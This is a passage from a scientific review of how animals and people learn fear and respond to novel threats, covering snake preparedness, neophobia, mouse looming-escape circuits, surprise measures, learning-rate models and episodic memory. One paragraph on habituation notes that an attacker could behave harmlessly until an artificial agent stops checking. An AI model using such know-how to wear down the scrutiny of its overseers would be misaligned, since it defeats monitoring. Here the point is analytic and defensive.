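The motmots' rule is crude, since it also protects harmless snakes with the right rings. UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001) describes a field test in the United States in which such mimics were protected only where coral snakes also live. Predators elsewhere evidently don't have a general dislike of bright rings. The result doesn't show whether the predators that do avoid them inherited the aversion, as motmots did, or learned it.

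### People and pictures of snakes

Many people fear snakes, spiders or heights, and far fewer fear guns, knives or electrical outlets, although bad experiences with the modern objects may be at least as common. In 1971 the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that evolution has prepared people to learn the older fears. As *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* explains, his theory predicts that people will learn these fears quickly, lose them slowly and keep them even after someone tells them the danger has passed.

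Laboratories test this with mild shocks and a measure of sweating. Stussi describes a typical procedure in *Affective and computational determinants of threat extinction biases*. Experimenters adjust the shock until the participant finds it uncomfortable but not painful, and attach two electrodes to the participant's fingers to measure the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. Pictures then appear for six seconds each. For example, one picture of a snake ends with a shock on five of its seven appearances, while a picture of a second snake never does. If skin conductance rises more after the first snake than after the second, the participant has learned the connection. In the last phase, called extinction, the shocks stop and the researchers measure how long the difference lasts.

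Åhs and colleagues (2018) systematically reviewed experiments of this kind and found weak support for the idea that fear of snakes and spiders takes longer to extinguish. Only 10 of the 27 tests they tabulated were statistically significant. Del Giudice replied in *Åhs et al.’s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness* that counting significant results is misleading when studies are small, because such studies often miss real effects.

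Del Giudice corrected some entries and examined the p-values of the 11 results he still counted as significant. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least that extreme by chance. If there were no effect and researchers had published only the results that were significant by chance, these p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. Instead, they clustered near zero, as they would if the effect were real.

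But the effect is probably small. When Del Giudice left out the work of Arne Öhman's group, which had reported the early successes, he estimated that the effect accounted for only about 1% of the relevant variation in people's responses. A study would need between 100 and 230 participants to detect an effect of that size reliably, but the median study had 54. He concluded that preparedness may be too weak to explain phobias, but that it is too early to dismiss the idea.

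Stussi's own analysis pooled four experiments with 247 people and modelled what they learned on each trial. In models of this type, the expectation of a shock, V, changes by

ΔV = α(λ − V),

where λ is 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it doesn't. The difference λ − V is the prediction error, and the learning rate α sets how far the expectation moves in response. Stussi allowed one learning rate for shocks and another for their absence. People learned from shocks at about the same rate whatever the picture, but they learned more slowly from the absence of shocks when the picture was threatening. To see how much this can matter, suppose someone starts extinction with an expectation of 0.8. After six harmless pictures, the expectation falls to 0.09 if the learning rate is 0.3, but only to 0.43 if it is 0.1.

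Stussi found that pleasant pictures, including babies, happy faces and erotic scenes, also slowed this kind of learning, and argues that people hold on to associations with anything that matters to them, whether or not it is dangerous. This is evidence against a mechanism that evolved only for threats, but weaker evidence against evolved priors in general, because babies and sex mattered to our ancestors too. Only one of the four experiments used snakes as the threat, and the other three used angry faces.

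There is less support for the prediction that prepared fears resist reassurance. Luck, Patterson and Lipp (2020), in *“Prepared” fear or socio-cultural learning?*, report that instruction eliminated newly learned fear of snakes and spiders, as it did for guns, and they take this to favour a cultural explanation. However, *Spider vs. guns* reports that the well-established biases in how people notice and expect to see spiders do not extend to guns. Davey (2010), in *Preparedness and phobias*, proposes instead that the uneven pattern of phobias comes from a general bias in what people expect, without specific evolved associations.

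Experiments on human adults are unlikely to settle whether people inherit a readiness to fear snakes. Nearly all adults have heard frightening stories about snakes before the experiment, so inherited readiness and culture can produce the same result. The monkey experiments are therefore better evidence for prepared fear, even though there are far fewer of them.

### Fear of the new

Prepared learning helps with particular dangers, but neophobia, the avoidance of things because they are new, is more general. An animal that hesitates at everything unfamiliar will also hesitate at a predator that none of its ancestors met, so neophobia is the most obvious candidate for a built-in defence against unknown dangers.

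Researchers usually measure an animal's fear of new things by how long it hesitates. In *Fear of the new?*, Szabo and Ringler (2022) tested 22 captive tokay geckos. They offered the geckos unfamiliar insects, held a familiar cricket next to an unfamiliar object such as a piece of egg carton, and timed how long each gecko took to leave a box and enter an empty tank. The geckos hesitated in all three situations.

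Even a simple delay can be hard to measure. When Szabo and Ringler timed how long a gecko took to strike an insect after first noticing it, two observers agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was only 0.36 when the timing started from the gecko's last look before striking.

*A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* (Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison so far, covering 1,439 birds of 136 species. Teams at 77 institutions timed how long each bird took to touch familiar food with and without a novel object beside it. Individuals differed consistently from one another, and so did species. Species with narrow diets were more neophobic than those with broad diets, and migratory species were more neophobic than non-migratory ones.

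These two findings support different explanations of why neophobia evolves. Migrants keep arriving in places whose dangers they have had little time to learn, so their caution may protect them from risk. In dietary specialists, neophobia may simply keep a species to the foods it already uses well, and may have little to do with danger. A bird that refuses to feed beside a strange object may therefore not be defending itself against predators.

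*A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* (Dorfman, Subach and Scharf, 2026) argues that researchers have divided up neophobia in the wrong way. A common scheme has separate categories for food, predators, objects, places and other animals, but the same behaviour can fit more than one. In the paper's example, a raven that avoids a scarecrow shows object neophobia if it sees an unfamiliar object and predator neophobia if it sees a possible predator, and nobody knows which it sees. Similarly, an animal that avoids a new place may fear hidden predators or unfamiliar food. And an animal that is slow to explore may just have little motivation to do so.

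They also reject the division between stimuli familiar to a lineage and stimuli completely new to it. In their model, based on fear circuits in the mammalian brain, an animal compares everything it consciously perceives with past experiences and innate fears, so nothing seems entirely new to it. How much it hesitates depends on how far those fears generalise to what it perceives, and on how much it has since learned to suppress them. For example, an animal once poisoned by one food may avoid another that looks similar.

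This is a reason not to treat the three grades of novelty as sharp categories in the animal's mind, though they still describe the history of its lineage. If Dorfman and colleagues are right, a predator that is new in kind is dangerous partly because the animal may find it similar to something harmless. Island bandicoots that ignore dogs might be making this mistake, or nothing about a dog may trigger any of their fears.

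Brown and colleagues (2013) found that fish became neophobic after exposure to high risk, and Szabo and Ringler cite this work as part of a wider pattern in which high risk increases neophobia and low risk decreases it. This is roughly how an animal should behave under the alarm threshold in Nesse's smoke detector principle. An animal has no record of how often a particular new thing is dangerous, but it may have some idea of how dangerous its surroundings are. Tests on animals from safe laboratories may therefore underestimate how cautious the same species would be in a dangerous place.

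### What hesitation costs

Miller and colleagues measured how long birds took to touch food. They write that neophobia affects survival, which is plausible, but these studies don't establish that it keeps animals alive. To show a survival benefit, researchers would have to expose groups of animals that differ in neophobia, but not in age, health or experience, to real predators and count the survivors.

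The argument that avoiding new things benefits an animal is again the smoke detector principle. But most new things an animal meets may well be harmless, so the opportunities it misses by avoiding them can add up. It misses unfamiliar foods and nesting sites, and it can't discover a use for a strange object if it stays away.

Studies of town birds give some idea of what animals can gain by being less cautious. Miller and colleagues describe earlier work in which common mynas, a species of starling, were less neophobic towards new foods in towns than in the countryside. In another study, birds of 12 species approached human litter more quickly in towns. These comparisons don't show whether bold birds move into towns or town life makes birds bold. The evidence that neophobia slows learning is mixed. Szabo and Ringler cite a study that found such a link in a South American bird of prey, and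 others that found none in a cichlid fish and a wall lizard.

### How harmless exposure can become a weakness

When an animal repeatedly meets something new without harm, its response fades, which is called habituation. Harmless exposure can also slow later learning, an effect called latent inhibition. An animal that has often heard a tone with no consequences will usually take longer to learn that the tone now signals a shock than an animal that has never heard it. Latent inhibition differs from extinction, in which harmless exposure reduces a fear the animal has already learned.

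*Fear inoculation among snake experts* looks for something similar in people.

In that study, snake experts, firefighters and students filled in questionnaires, and people with more experience of snakes feared them less. The paper suggests that harmless exposure might "immunize" people against this fear. But people who are terrified of snakes rarely choose to work with them, so the experts may have been less fearful from the start. The questionnaires also measured existing fear, not how fast people learned a new one.

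Both habituation and latent inhibition make sense if dangers stay the same. Suppose a mouse knows nothing about a new kind of object except that its chance of being dangerous is fixed. After n harmless encounters, a standard rule in probability theory (Laplace's rule of succession) puts the chance of danger next time at

1 / (n + 2).

A mouse that flees whenever it estimates the chance of danger at more than 1 in 100 would flee from the object at first. By the hundredth encounter, after 99 harmless ones, its estimate would be 1 in 101, so it would stay.

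An adversary can exploit this because it chooses when to do harm. After a predator passes by 99 times without attacking, the mouse has an accurate record of the past but wrongly expects the next pass to be safe. If the predator then attacks and the mouse survives, latent inhibition may slow the mouse in learning that the predator is dangerous. An artificial agent that becomes less suspicious of whatever has been harmless so far would have the same weakness, and an attacker could behave well until the agent stopped checking.

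Once an animal has learned a fear, slow extinction offers some protection because an adversary has to wait longer for the fear to fade. However, the animal also spends longer avoiding things that have become safe. With the learning rule above and a starting expectation of 0.8, it takes 13 harmless encounters to bring the expectation below 0.01 at a learning rate of 0.3, but 42 at a rate of 0.1. These figures are only calculations from the rule, since none of the experiments described here included an opponent that adapted to what the animal had learned.

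### Old threats and harmless novelties

The best evidence of evolved priors comes mostly from experiments using threats that are new to the individual but old to its lineage. Rats' ancestors ate spoiled food, motmots' ancestors lived among coral snakes, and rhesus monkeys evolved in India, which has many venomous snakes. The toy crocodile is harder to classify. If crocodiles hunted the monkeys' ancestors, it is an old threat, like the snakes. If they didn't, the monkeys extended a readiness to fear snakes to something that resembled one, which would be a small example of an evolved prior helping with a new threat.

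Neophobia tests come closer to presenting animals with new kinds of things, such as egg cartons, which no gecko's ancestors encountered. Because an egg carton is harmless, these tests show that animals hesitate at unfamiliar objects but don't show that hesitating would save them from an unfamiliar predator.

The 1966 rat experiment included one danger that was new in kind, although it was not designed to test this. Some of the rats became ill from radiation, which they could not have tasted. Their evolved bias led them to blame the taste of the water, as they would have blamed the taste of a spoiled meal. They learned to avoid harmless sweet water, but avoiding it would not have protected them from another dose of radiation.

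## How brains signal surprise and danger

The rats learned to avoid sweet water, but their behaviour doesn't show how their brains learned this. Neuroscientists have made the most progress on a simpler case, the response of mice to a dark disc that expands overhead like a diving bird. Mice respond to the disc without training, so researchers can trace the signal from the eye to the decision to run.

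A new kind of threat may not set off any such alarm. The animal then has to notice that its expectations were wrong. Researchers study this ability mainly by fitting learning models to data on choices, sweating and brain activity.

### An inborn alarm in mice

Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put mice one at a time in a box with a monitor over most of its ceiling and a nest in one corner. After ten minutes, a black disc that the mouse had never seen before appeared directly overhead and grew to ten times its original width in a quarter of a second. Most of the ten mice in the first test ran to the nest, and the others froze. Three started running before the disc reached its full size.

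The researchers then varied the disc. No mouse fled within a second from an expanding white disc, a shrinking white disc or a disc that darkened without growing, although some ran later. An expanding dark disc below the floor had no effect. A disc that expanded ten times more slowly did not trigger quick escapes.

The alarm therefore responds to something dark that grows quickly overhead. Hawks, falling branches and drones all fit this description, so an old defence can work against some new threats. It is less useful against a predator that comes from another direction. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, mice fled in 75% of trials when a disc expanded overhead. When it expanded to one side, they fled in only 53% of trials and took about four times as long to start.

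An inborn response can appear some time after birth. *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice* reports that 11 of 12 mice did not flee from the disc at 16 days old, a few days after their eyes had opened. Living conditions may also matter. Yilmaz and Meister moved their laboratory during the study. The mice at Harvard always fled, but some at Caltech froze, and the researchers suspect that differences in housing were responsible.

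### The circuit that sets the escape threshold

The alarm passes through two areas of the midbrain. The superior colliculus receives signals directly from the eyes, and its deeper layers connect to the periaqueductal grey, which can start an escape. *A synaptic threshold mechanism for computing escape decisions* (Evans, Stempel and colleagues, 2018) traces how these areas produce the decision to flee. Mice fled more often and more vigorously when the disc had higher contrast with its background. Activity in the colliculus rose with the strength of the threat, whereas activity in the periaqueductal grey reflected whether the mouse chose to escape.

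Recordings can't establish that an area causes a behaviour, so the researchers also switched cells off and on. Silencing the periaqueductal grey with a drug made mice freeze instead of flee, and silencing the colliculus largely stopped them from defending themselves. Silencing the amygdala, which popular accounts often call the brain's fear centre, made escapes less vigorous but did not prevent them, although this test used only four mice. Activating cells in either midbrain area with light made mice flee with no threat in sight.

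The connection between the colliculus and the periaqueductal grey is weak and unreliable, so weak activity in the colliculus usually has no effect, but strong activity makes the mouse run. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Primed to fire* (2026) describes a preprint from the same laboratory with more detailed recordings. Some cells in the periaqueductal grey fired at a threat even when the mouse stayed put, and whether it escaped depended on how many fired. The cells responded the same way to a threatening sound as to a disc, so they seem to carry a general command to escape.

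This resembles the alarm threshold in Nesse's smoke detector principle. But activity in the colliculus varies with how conspicuous the disc is, and a conspicuous object isn't always likely to be a predator. The experiments also didn't measure what a mouse loses by fleeing needlessly, so they can't show whether its threshold matches the principle.

### How experience changes an inborn response

Other cells can make escape more or less likely. *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior* describes an inhibitory pathway into the colliculus. When researchers activated it, escapes from a disc of medium contrast fell from 71% of trials to 30%. Stempel, Evans and colleagues (2024) examined inhibitory cells in the periaqueductal grey that also help control escape (*Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape*).

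A mouse's recent history can have an even larger effect. In *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice*, Lenzi, Cossell and colleagues (2022) found that mice fled in 95% of trials after living alone for two to seven days, compared with 58% for mice that shared a large pen. The team then confined solitary mice to the area below the monitor and showed them 24 discs, one every 40 seconds, starting with faint ones. After about 16 minutes of these harmless discs, the mice fled from the standard disc in only 3% of trials, and the four that the team tested two weeks later still did not flee.

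The mice still ran from a burst of noise and retreated from live crickets, so they had not become generally fearless. The number of discs did not explain the change either. Another group saw three standard discs shortly before the same treatment and fled from all three. These mice had seen more discs in total, but they still fled in 72% of later trials. Their recent escapes seem to have preserved their escape response.

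In *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, Conway, Autore and colleagues (2025) weakened the innate fear response of mice to a disc by showing it repeatedly without harm over six days. The response was still weak three weeks later, and also in an unfamiliar box. When the researchers then paired the disc with an electric shock, the mice began freezing at it again but did not go back to running for shelter. The midbrain's response to the disc did not recover. Unlike the original response, the renewed fear depended on cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory.

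Bad experiences can also make animals more cautious. *Prefrontal control of superior colliculus modulates innate escape behavior following adversity* reports that mice kept a greater safety distance long after a shock they could not escape.

Lenzi's result makes the danger of habituation concrete. A short series of harmless approaches can suppress a defence that took many generations to evolve.

### Defences change as a threat gets closer

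Animals often try other defences before fleeing. In 1988 the psychologists Michael Fanselow and Laurie Lester proposed that an animal's defence depends on how close it seems to being caught, which they called predatory imminence. A rat that has to feed in a dangerous area may eat fewer, larger meals so it leaves its nest less often. If it detects a predator at a distance, it tends to freeze. When it is about to be attacked, it bolts, jumps or bites. Other researchers add an assessment stage, in which the rat stretches towards a possible threat to look and sniff.

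In 2007, Dean Mobbs and colleagues studied a similar progression in people. Volunteers in a brain scanner moved through a computer maze while being chased by a virtual predator that could give them a real shock if it caught them. As the predator came closer, activity shifted from the prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning, to the periaqueductal grey.

The stages don't always come in the same order. In *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, some mice froze as soon as the disc expanded, while others fled first and froze afterwards. The order may also depend on whether a mouse has somewhere to run or already knows where its shelter is. *Induction of flight via midbrain projections to the cuneiform nucleus* describes earlier experiments in which stimulating cells in the periaqueductal grey caused both freezing and flight, with flight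 becoming more dominant as the stimulation got stronger. This is consistent with a growing alarm signal moving an animal from one defence to the next, although artificial stimulation may not work like a real threat.

*Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* points out that animals often delay fleeing after they detect a predator. This gives them time to learn more about an unfamiliar animal while they can still get away. But they first have to treat the animal as a possible threat, and waiting is risky if it moves much faster than the predators they know.

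### Two meanings of surprise

In everyday language, a surprising event is one that a person did not expect. Researchers use the word for two different quantities. One measures how improbable an observation was:

surprise = −log₂ P(o),

where P(o) is the probability that the animal's model of the world gave to observation o. The unit is the bit. An event with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits.

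The other quantity, often called Bayesian surprise, measures how far an observation changes the animal's beliefs:

Bayesian surprise = Σ P(h|o) log₂ [P(h|o) / P(h)].

Here h is a hypothesis the animal is considering, P(h) is the probability the animal gives it before the observation o, and P(h|o) is the probability it gives it afterwards. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

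Suppose a mouse expects leaves to rustle at one of 1,024 equally likely places. Wherever the rustle comes from, its improbability is 10 bits. But if the place doesn't change anything else the mouse believes, the Bayesian surprise is zero.

Now suppose the mouse thinks there is a 10% chance that an owl hunts nearby. It expects to see a certain shadow on 50% of nights if there is an owl and 5% if there isn't. The shadow has an overall probability of 9.5%, so seeing it gives a surprise of about 3.4 bits. The mouse's belief in an owl rises from 10% to 53%, which is a Bayesian surprise of about 0.8 bits. The mouse learned more from the shadow than from the rustle, even though the shadow was much more likely.

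Jill O'Reilly and colleagues separated surprise from changes in belief in a 2013 brain-scanning experiment. Volunteers looked at targets that usually appeared in a predictable area. Some unexpected targets signaled that the area had changed, while others were marked as exceptions. Activity in part of the parietal cortex tracked surprise that required a new eye movement, whereas activity in the anterior cingulate cortex tracked changes in belief. The brain therefore seems to treat an odd event differently from one that requires it to update its expectations.

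Both formulas work only if the model already gives the event some probability. If an animal's model gives the event zero probability, the event's improbability is infinite and the rule for updating beliefs no longer works. A model can avoid this by reserving some probability for "something else", but that doesn't describe what the something else might do.

### How surprise changes learning

The learning rule in Stussi's analysis of fear experiments is a simple version of one that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Their full rule covers several cues at once:

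ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV).

V is how strongly one cue predicts an outcome, ΣV is the combined prediction from all the cues present, and λ is the outcome that occurs. The constants α and β depend on how noticeable the cue and the outcome are. An animal learns only when the outcome differs from the combined prediction.

Learning from prediction errors explains blocking, an effect Leon Kamin found in rats. Rats first learned that a noise predicted a shock. When a light then accompanied the noise before each shock, they learned little about the light, because the noise already predicted the shock and the prediction error was close to zero. Blocking saves effort in a stable world, but it could stop an animal from noticing a second sign of danger.

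John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed in 1980 that surprise also changes how much attention an animal pays to a cue, and so how fast it learns about it. Many researchers now combine their idea with a prediction-error rule:

ΔV = αₜ(λₜ − Vₜ)

αₜ₊₁ = η|λₜ − Vₜ| + (1 − η)αₜ.

The learning rate α now changes from one trial to the next, and η sets how strongly the latest error affects it. Suppose an animal has heard a tone many times without harm, so that it expects no shock and its learning rate has fallen to 0.1. If η is 0.5 and the next three tones each come with a shock, the rule gives these values:

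| Shock | Learning rate | Expectation before | Prediction error | Expectation after | Expectation after, if the rate stays at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Third | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.27 |

The animal learns least from the first shock, as in latent inhibition, but that shock prepares it to learn from the second. After the third shock, the learning rate falls to 0.57 because the shocks have become less surprising.

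There is evidence for both parts of the rule. In 2010, Joshua Johansen and colleagues reported that cells in the rat amygdala and periaqueductal grey responded more to unexpected shocks than to expected ones. So one of the areas that launch escape may also help the animal learn what to escape from. The following year, Jian Li and colleagues found that a combined rule described people's fear learning better than a rule with a fixed learning rate. In their brain scans, amygdala activity followed the changing learning rate, while activity in the striatum, deep in the forebrain, followed prediction errors. The scans support the idea that the brain tracks both quantities, but other equations could produce similar patterns.

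### Noise, change and new situations

A large prediction error can occur even when the world hasn't changed. In 2005, Angela Yu and Peter Dayan distinguished expected uncertainty, which is unreliability the animal already knows about, from unexpected uncertainty, which arises when events violate even expectations that allow for that unreliability. Unexpected uncertainty suggests that the old rules no longer hold.

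For example, a mouse might find seeds under one bush on 90% of nights and under another on 60%. If nothing has changed, the chance of three empty nights in a row is 1 in 1,000 at the first bush and about 1 in 16 at the second. Three empty nights are therefore much stronger evidence of a change at the first bush.

Yu and Dayan proposed that the brain chemicals acetylcholine and noradrenaline signal expected and unexpected uncertainty, respectively. Louise Marshall and colleagues tested this in 2016 by giving volunteers drugs that block acetylcholine, noradrenaline or dopamine. The drugs affected different parts of learning about uncertainty, which partly supports the proposal. But the researchers inferred these effects using their own model of learning, and neither acetylcholine nor noradrenaline has only one function.

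Learning should also be faster when the world changes often. In a 2007 study by Timothy Behrens and colleagues, people chose between two options whose chances of paying out were stable in one phase and switched repeatedly in another. They learned faster in the changeable, or volatile, phase, and activity in their anterior cingulate cortex followed a model's estimate of the task's volatility. In 2015, Michael Browning and colleagues used electric shocks in a similar task and found that anxious people adjusted their learning rate less.

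These studies varied how often the rules changed more than how random the outcomes were. Both make outcomes harder to predict, but an animal should learn faster when the rules keep changing and more slowly when the outcomes are merely noisy. Payam Piray and Nathaniel Daw varied both in two large experiments reported in 2024. As the theory predicts, people learned faster when the rules changed more often and more slowly when the outcomes were noisier. This is good evidence that people can tell the two apart in a simple task, but weaker evidence that their brains carry out the particular calculations in the model.

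Another approach is to ask whether an event belongs to a familiar situation at all. In latent-cause models, which Samuel Gershman, David Blei and Yael Niv applied to fear learning in 2010, the learner sorts its experiences by the hidden causes that might have produced them. A common version gives the following probability, before the learner considers the details of an event, that it comes from a new cause:

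P(new) = c / (n + c),

where n is the number of earlier events and c is the learner's general readiness to suspect something new. Suppose c is 1 and a mouse has had 20 encounters that it attributes to one cause. The chance that the next has a new cause is 1 in 21. Now the encounter turns out to be painful. If the mouse expects pain from the old cause 1% of the time and from a new cause 50% of the time, the probability of a new cause rises to 71%.

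These models explain why extinguished fear can return. After a run of shocks, an animal may attribute a sudden run of harmless tones to a new cause and keep its fear of the old one. If so, making the shocks gradually rarer should prevent fear from returning better than stopping them abruptly, because the animal has less reason to infer a new cause. Gershman and colleagues tested this on rats in 2013, and fear returned less after the gradual procedure. However, Samuel Paskewitz and colleagues showed in 2022 that modified Rescorla–Wagner models could also account for returning fear, so the rats' behaviour supports the prediction but doesn't prove that their brains sort events into hidden causes.

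### Safety and efficiency in human choice

An animal that avoids anything that might hurt it is safe but learns little. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision making* (2024), Pranav Mahajan and colleagues asked whether an inborn tendency to withdraw from threats could help with this trade-off. In their model, one system learns the value of each action from all its rewards and punishments, while a separate fear system learns only about punishment and pushes the agent to withdraw. Put simply, the agent's preference for an action is

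(1 − ω)Q + ωF,

where Q is the learned value of the action, F is the push from the fear system and ω is the weight given to fear.

Suppose approaching an object has a learned value of 2, the fear system values approaching at −3, and both systems value withdrawing at 0. When the fear system's weight, ω, is 0.2, approaching scores 1 and the agent approaches, but when ω is 0.6, approaching scores −1 and the agent withdraws. In the model, ω rises after large prediction errors, much as the learning rate does in the Pearce–Hall rule, and falls as outcomes become predictable.

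In simulations, a fixed fear bias made agents safer but slowed their learning, while a flexible bias kept much of the safety with less loss of efficiency. The researchers then tested people in a virtual-reality task where wrongly approaching or withdrawing could lead to a painful shock. A model with a flexible bias described people's choices and reaction times better than one with a fixed bias.

This supports the idea that people rely more on fear when they are uncertain. Most of the evidence that this reliance is useful comes from the simulations, since no participant faced serious harm. The fear system also had to learn from pain, which participants already knew to be bad, but a real threat may kill an animal before causing any pain it could learn from.

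### From surprise to danger

None of these measures of surprise depends on whether an event is harmful. If the shadow in the earlier example came from a harmless pigeon instead of an owl, and the probabilities stayed the same, neither kind of surprise would change. In the Pearce–Hall rule, an unexpected shock and the unexpected absence of one can raise the learning rate equally. Surprise shows that the animal's model is wrong, but the animal needs other information to judge whether the event is dangerous.

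Conway and colleagues repeated their mouse experiment with a disc that darkened without expanding. The mice reared up on their hind legs more when they first saw it, so they had noticed it, but they did not freeze or run for shelter. They still showed no fear of it after the researchers paired it with a shock, although the same treatment had restored fear of the expanding disc. The groups were small, but earlier harmless exposure can't easily explain the difference, because both discs had been harmless for days.

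Inborn fears give an animal some of the information it has not yet learned. Dorfman and colleagues describe these fears as shortcuts that start broad and become more specific with experience. An inexperienced animal is safer being wary of all long, slithering creatures than of only one venomous species. Pain signals a wider range of dangers, but only after contact.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) includes keeping track of uncertainty in its definition of a robust AI system. But as with the strange mushroom, an agent that knows it is unsure still needs a way to decide what to do. Simply minimising surprise, as some artificial agents do, would not be enough, because a harmful situation can be perfectly predictable.

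The latent-cause example contains an assumption of this kind. The mouse expected a new cause to bring pain 50% of the time, but it could not have learned that figure from the old cause. Under the 1-in-100 rule, a mouse that is certain an animal is new will flee if it puts the chance of harm from new things at 50%, but stay if it puts that chance at 1 in 1,000, even though it recognises the novelty equally well in both cases.

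## Memory for single events, in animals and machines

An animal has to learn from its first near miss. A mouse that escapes from an owl can't safely repeat the experience to check what it learned. Under the simple learning rule from the fear experiments, a mouse with a learning rate of 0.1 needs seven attacks before its expectation of an attack passes 50%. If each attack kills 30% of the time, only about 8% of mice survive seven. A machine doesn't face this risk in simulation, so it can crash a car a million times and learn from the average.

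A low alarm threshold solves part of the problem. With a threshold of 1 in 100, the same mouse flees the next time after one attack, but stays again after 22 harmless visits. One attack also doesn't show the mouse what to flee from. The owl came at a certain hour, in a certain clearing, after a certain sound, and any of these could be the warning sign. An animal that has survived only one attack needs either an inherited bias about what to blame, like the one that lets rats learn to avoid a taste after one illness, or a record of the details that it can use later.

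### Episodic memory and fast conditioning

The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, which is memory of single events, from semantic memory, which is memory of facts. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, gives the example of a person who remembers a trip to Paris (episodic) and also knows that Paris is the capital of France (semantic). Tulving's strict definition of episodic memory includes the conscious experience of mentally returning to the event. Many researchers who study animals use a looser, testable definition, memory for what happened, where and when.

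The best-known test used scrub jays, birds that hide food. In 1998, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let jays hide wax worms and peanuts in trays of sand. Jays prefer worms, but worms rot. After four hours the birds searched mainly where they had hidden worms, and after about five days they searched mainly for peanuts. For other jays, the researchers had always replaced the old worms with fresh ones. Those birds kept searching for worms after five days. Before the tests, the researchers removed the food and changed the sand, so the birds could not have found the food by smell.

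*Why might animals remember?* (Boyle and Brown, 2024) describes later experiments in which jays changed their searches after discovering that a food decayed at an unexpected rate. Rats have had mixed results in tests of what-where-when memory, and cuttlefish have passed some tests despite having no hippocampus. Many researchers call this memory "episodic-like", because a bird's behaviour doesn't reveal whether it relives anything. Boyle and Brown also write that nobody has conclusively established what episodic memory evolved to do. The jay experiments are about stored food, so they are only indirect evidence that animals use such memories to avoid danger.

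In 2017, Ruben Vale, Dominic Evans and Tiago Branco found that a frightened mouse runs to where it remembers a shelter, and that one visit of less than 20 seconds is enough to form the memory. When the researchers moved the shelter, mice could still run to its old position, but they soon adjusted to changes. They could also switch from fleeing to freezing when there was nowhere to hide. The inborn escape response therefore uses a location that the mouse learned minutes earlier. The mouse has to know where the shelter is, but it doesn't have to remember the visit itself.

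Fast conditioning can also happen without episodic memory. In 1911, the psychologist Édouard Claparède described a patient with amnesia whose hand he had pricked with a hidden pin. She later refused to shake hands with him but couldn't say what had happened. In 1995, Antoine Bechara and colleagues repeatedly showed patients with different brain damage a coloured slide followed by a loud horn. A patient with damage to the hippocampus sweated at the slide but couldn't report which colour had come before the horn. A patient with damage to the amygdala could report the colour but didn't sweat at the slide.

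Conditioning changes how an animal responds to a cue, whereas an episodic memory keeps details whose meaning may become clear later. Suppose the mouse heard a click before the owl attacked and later discovers that owls click their beaks. If it remembers the attack, it can infer that the click came from the owl. DeChant describes such reinterpretation in people, but it is much harder to demonstrate in a mouse.

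### When one episode is better than an average

In *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* (2007), Lengyel and Dayan asked why an animal should act on one remembered occasion when it could use statistics from all its past experience. They considered three ways to choose an action. A planner uses a model of the world to search through possible sequences of actions. A habit system stores a running value for each action and updates it slowly. An episodic controller stores a sequence of actions that led to an unusually good result and repeats that sequence from the same starting point.

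Planning makes the best use of scarce data in principle, but a long search overloads working memory. Lengyel and Dayan treat the resulting mistakes as random noise, and this noise causes the most harm when the animal has little experience. For example, suppose an animal is choosing between two actions, and noise with a standard deviation of 2 is added separately to its estimate of each action's value. If its experience suggests that one action is better by 3 units, it chooses the wrong one about 14% of the time. If it has so little experience that it estimates a difference of only 0.5, the error rate rises to about 43%.

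In Lengyel and Dayan's simulations, each choice led at random to one of several new states, and a reward came at the end. The episodic controller beat the noisy planner early on, and its advantage lasted longer when each action could lead to more states. Its performance then levelled off and stayed rather poor, because a sequence that worked once is often not the best available. Lengyel and Dayan set the amount of noise by hand, so the simulations show that stored episodes can work better than planning, but not how often they do in real brains. They did not simulate the habit system, and relied on earlier work for the claim that habits do even worse when experience is scarce.

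Gershman and Daw (2016), in *Reinforcement learning and episodic memory in humans and animals*, extend the argument to more realistic settings. An animal in the wild may never meet exactly the same situation twice, and its actions can have consequences much later. They argue that remembering individual events lets a learner estimate values from very little data and connect an action with a delayed result.

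There is some evidence that people use memory this way. In *Uncertainty alters the balance between incremental learning and episodic memory*, Nicholas, Daw and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between two decks of cards. One deck was luckier at any given time, and some cards showed an object the player had seen before, worth exactly the same as before. People relied more on their memory of the object when the decks' luck changed often. This fits the theory, since a running average is less reliable when conditions change. However, an adversary would have no reason to let the objects keep their value.

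The theory is also less relevant to danger than it seems, because Lengyel and Dayan's controller stores only sequences that ended better than expected and so has no record of disasters. *Hippocampal-cingulate dynamics in the human brain link reinforcement-learning and memory* (Qasim, Panov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar bias in neurosurgical patients who played a gambling game. Larger-than-expected rewards predicted which pictures the patients would recognise. The stakes were only money, though, and a near-fatal event may leave a much stronger memory than a lost bet.

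### Estimating danger from similar episodes

An agent that never sees the same situation twice has to use memories of similar ones. Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, estimate the value of an action as a weighted average of what happened when the agent took it before:

V = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = kᵢ / Σ kⱼ.

Here vᵢ is the value stored with episode i, and kᵢ is the similarity between that episode and the present. Dividing by the total similarity makes the weights add up to 1. The similarity is

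kᵢ = 1 / (dᵢ² + δ),

where dᵢ is the distance between the two situations, as the agent's neural network represents them, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

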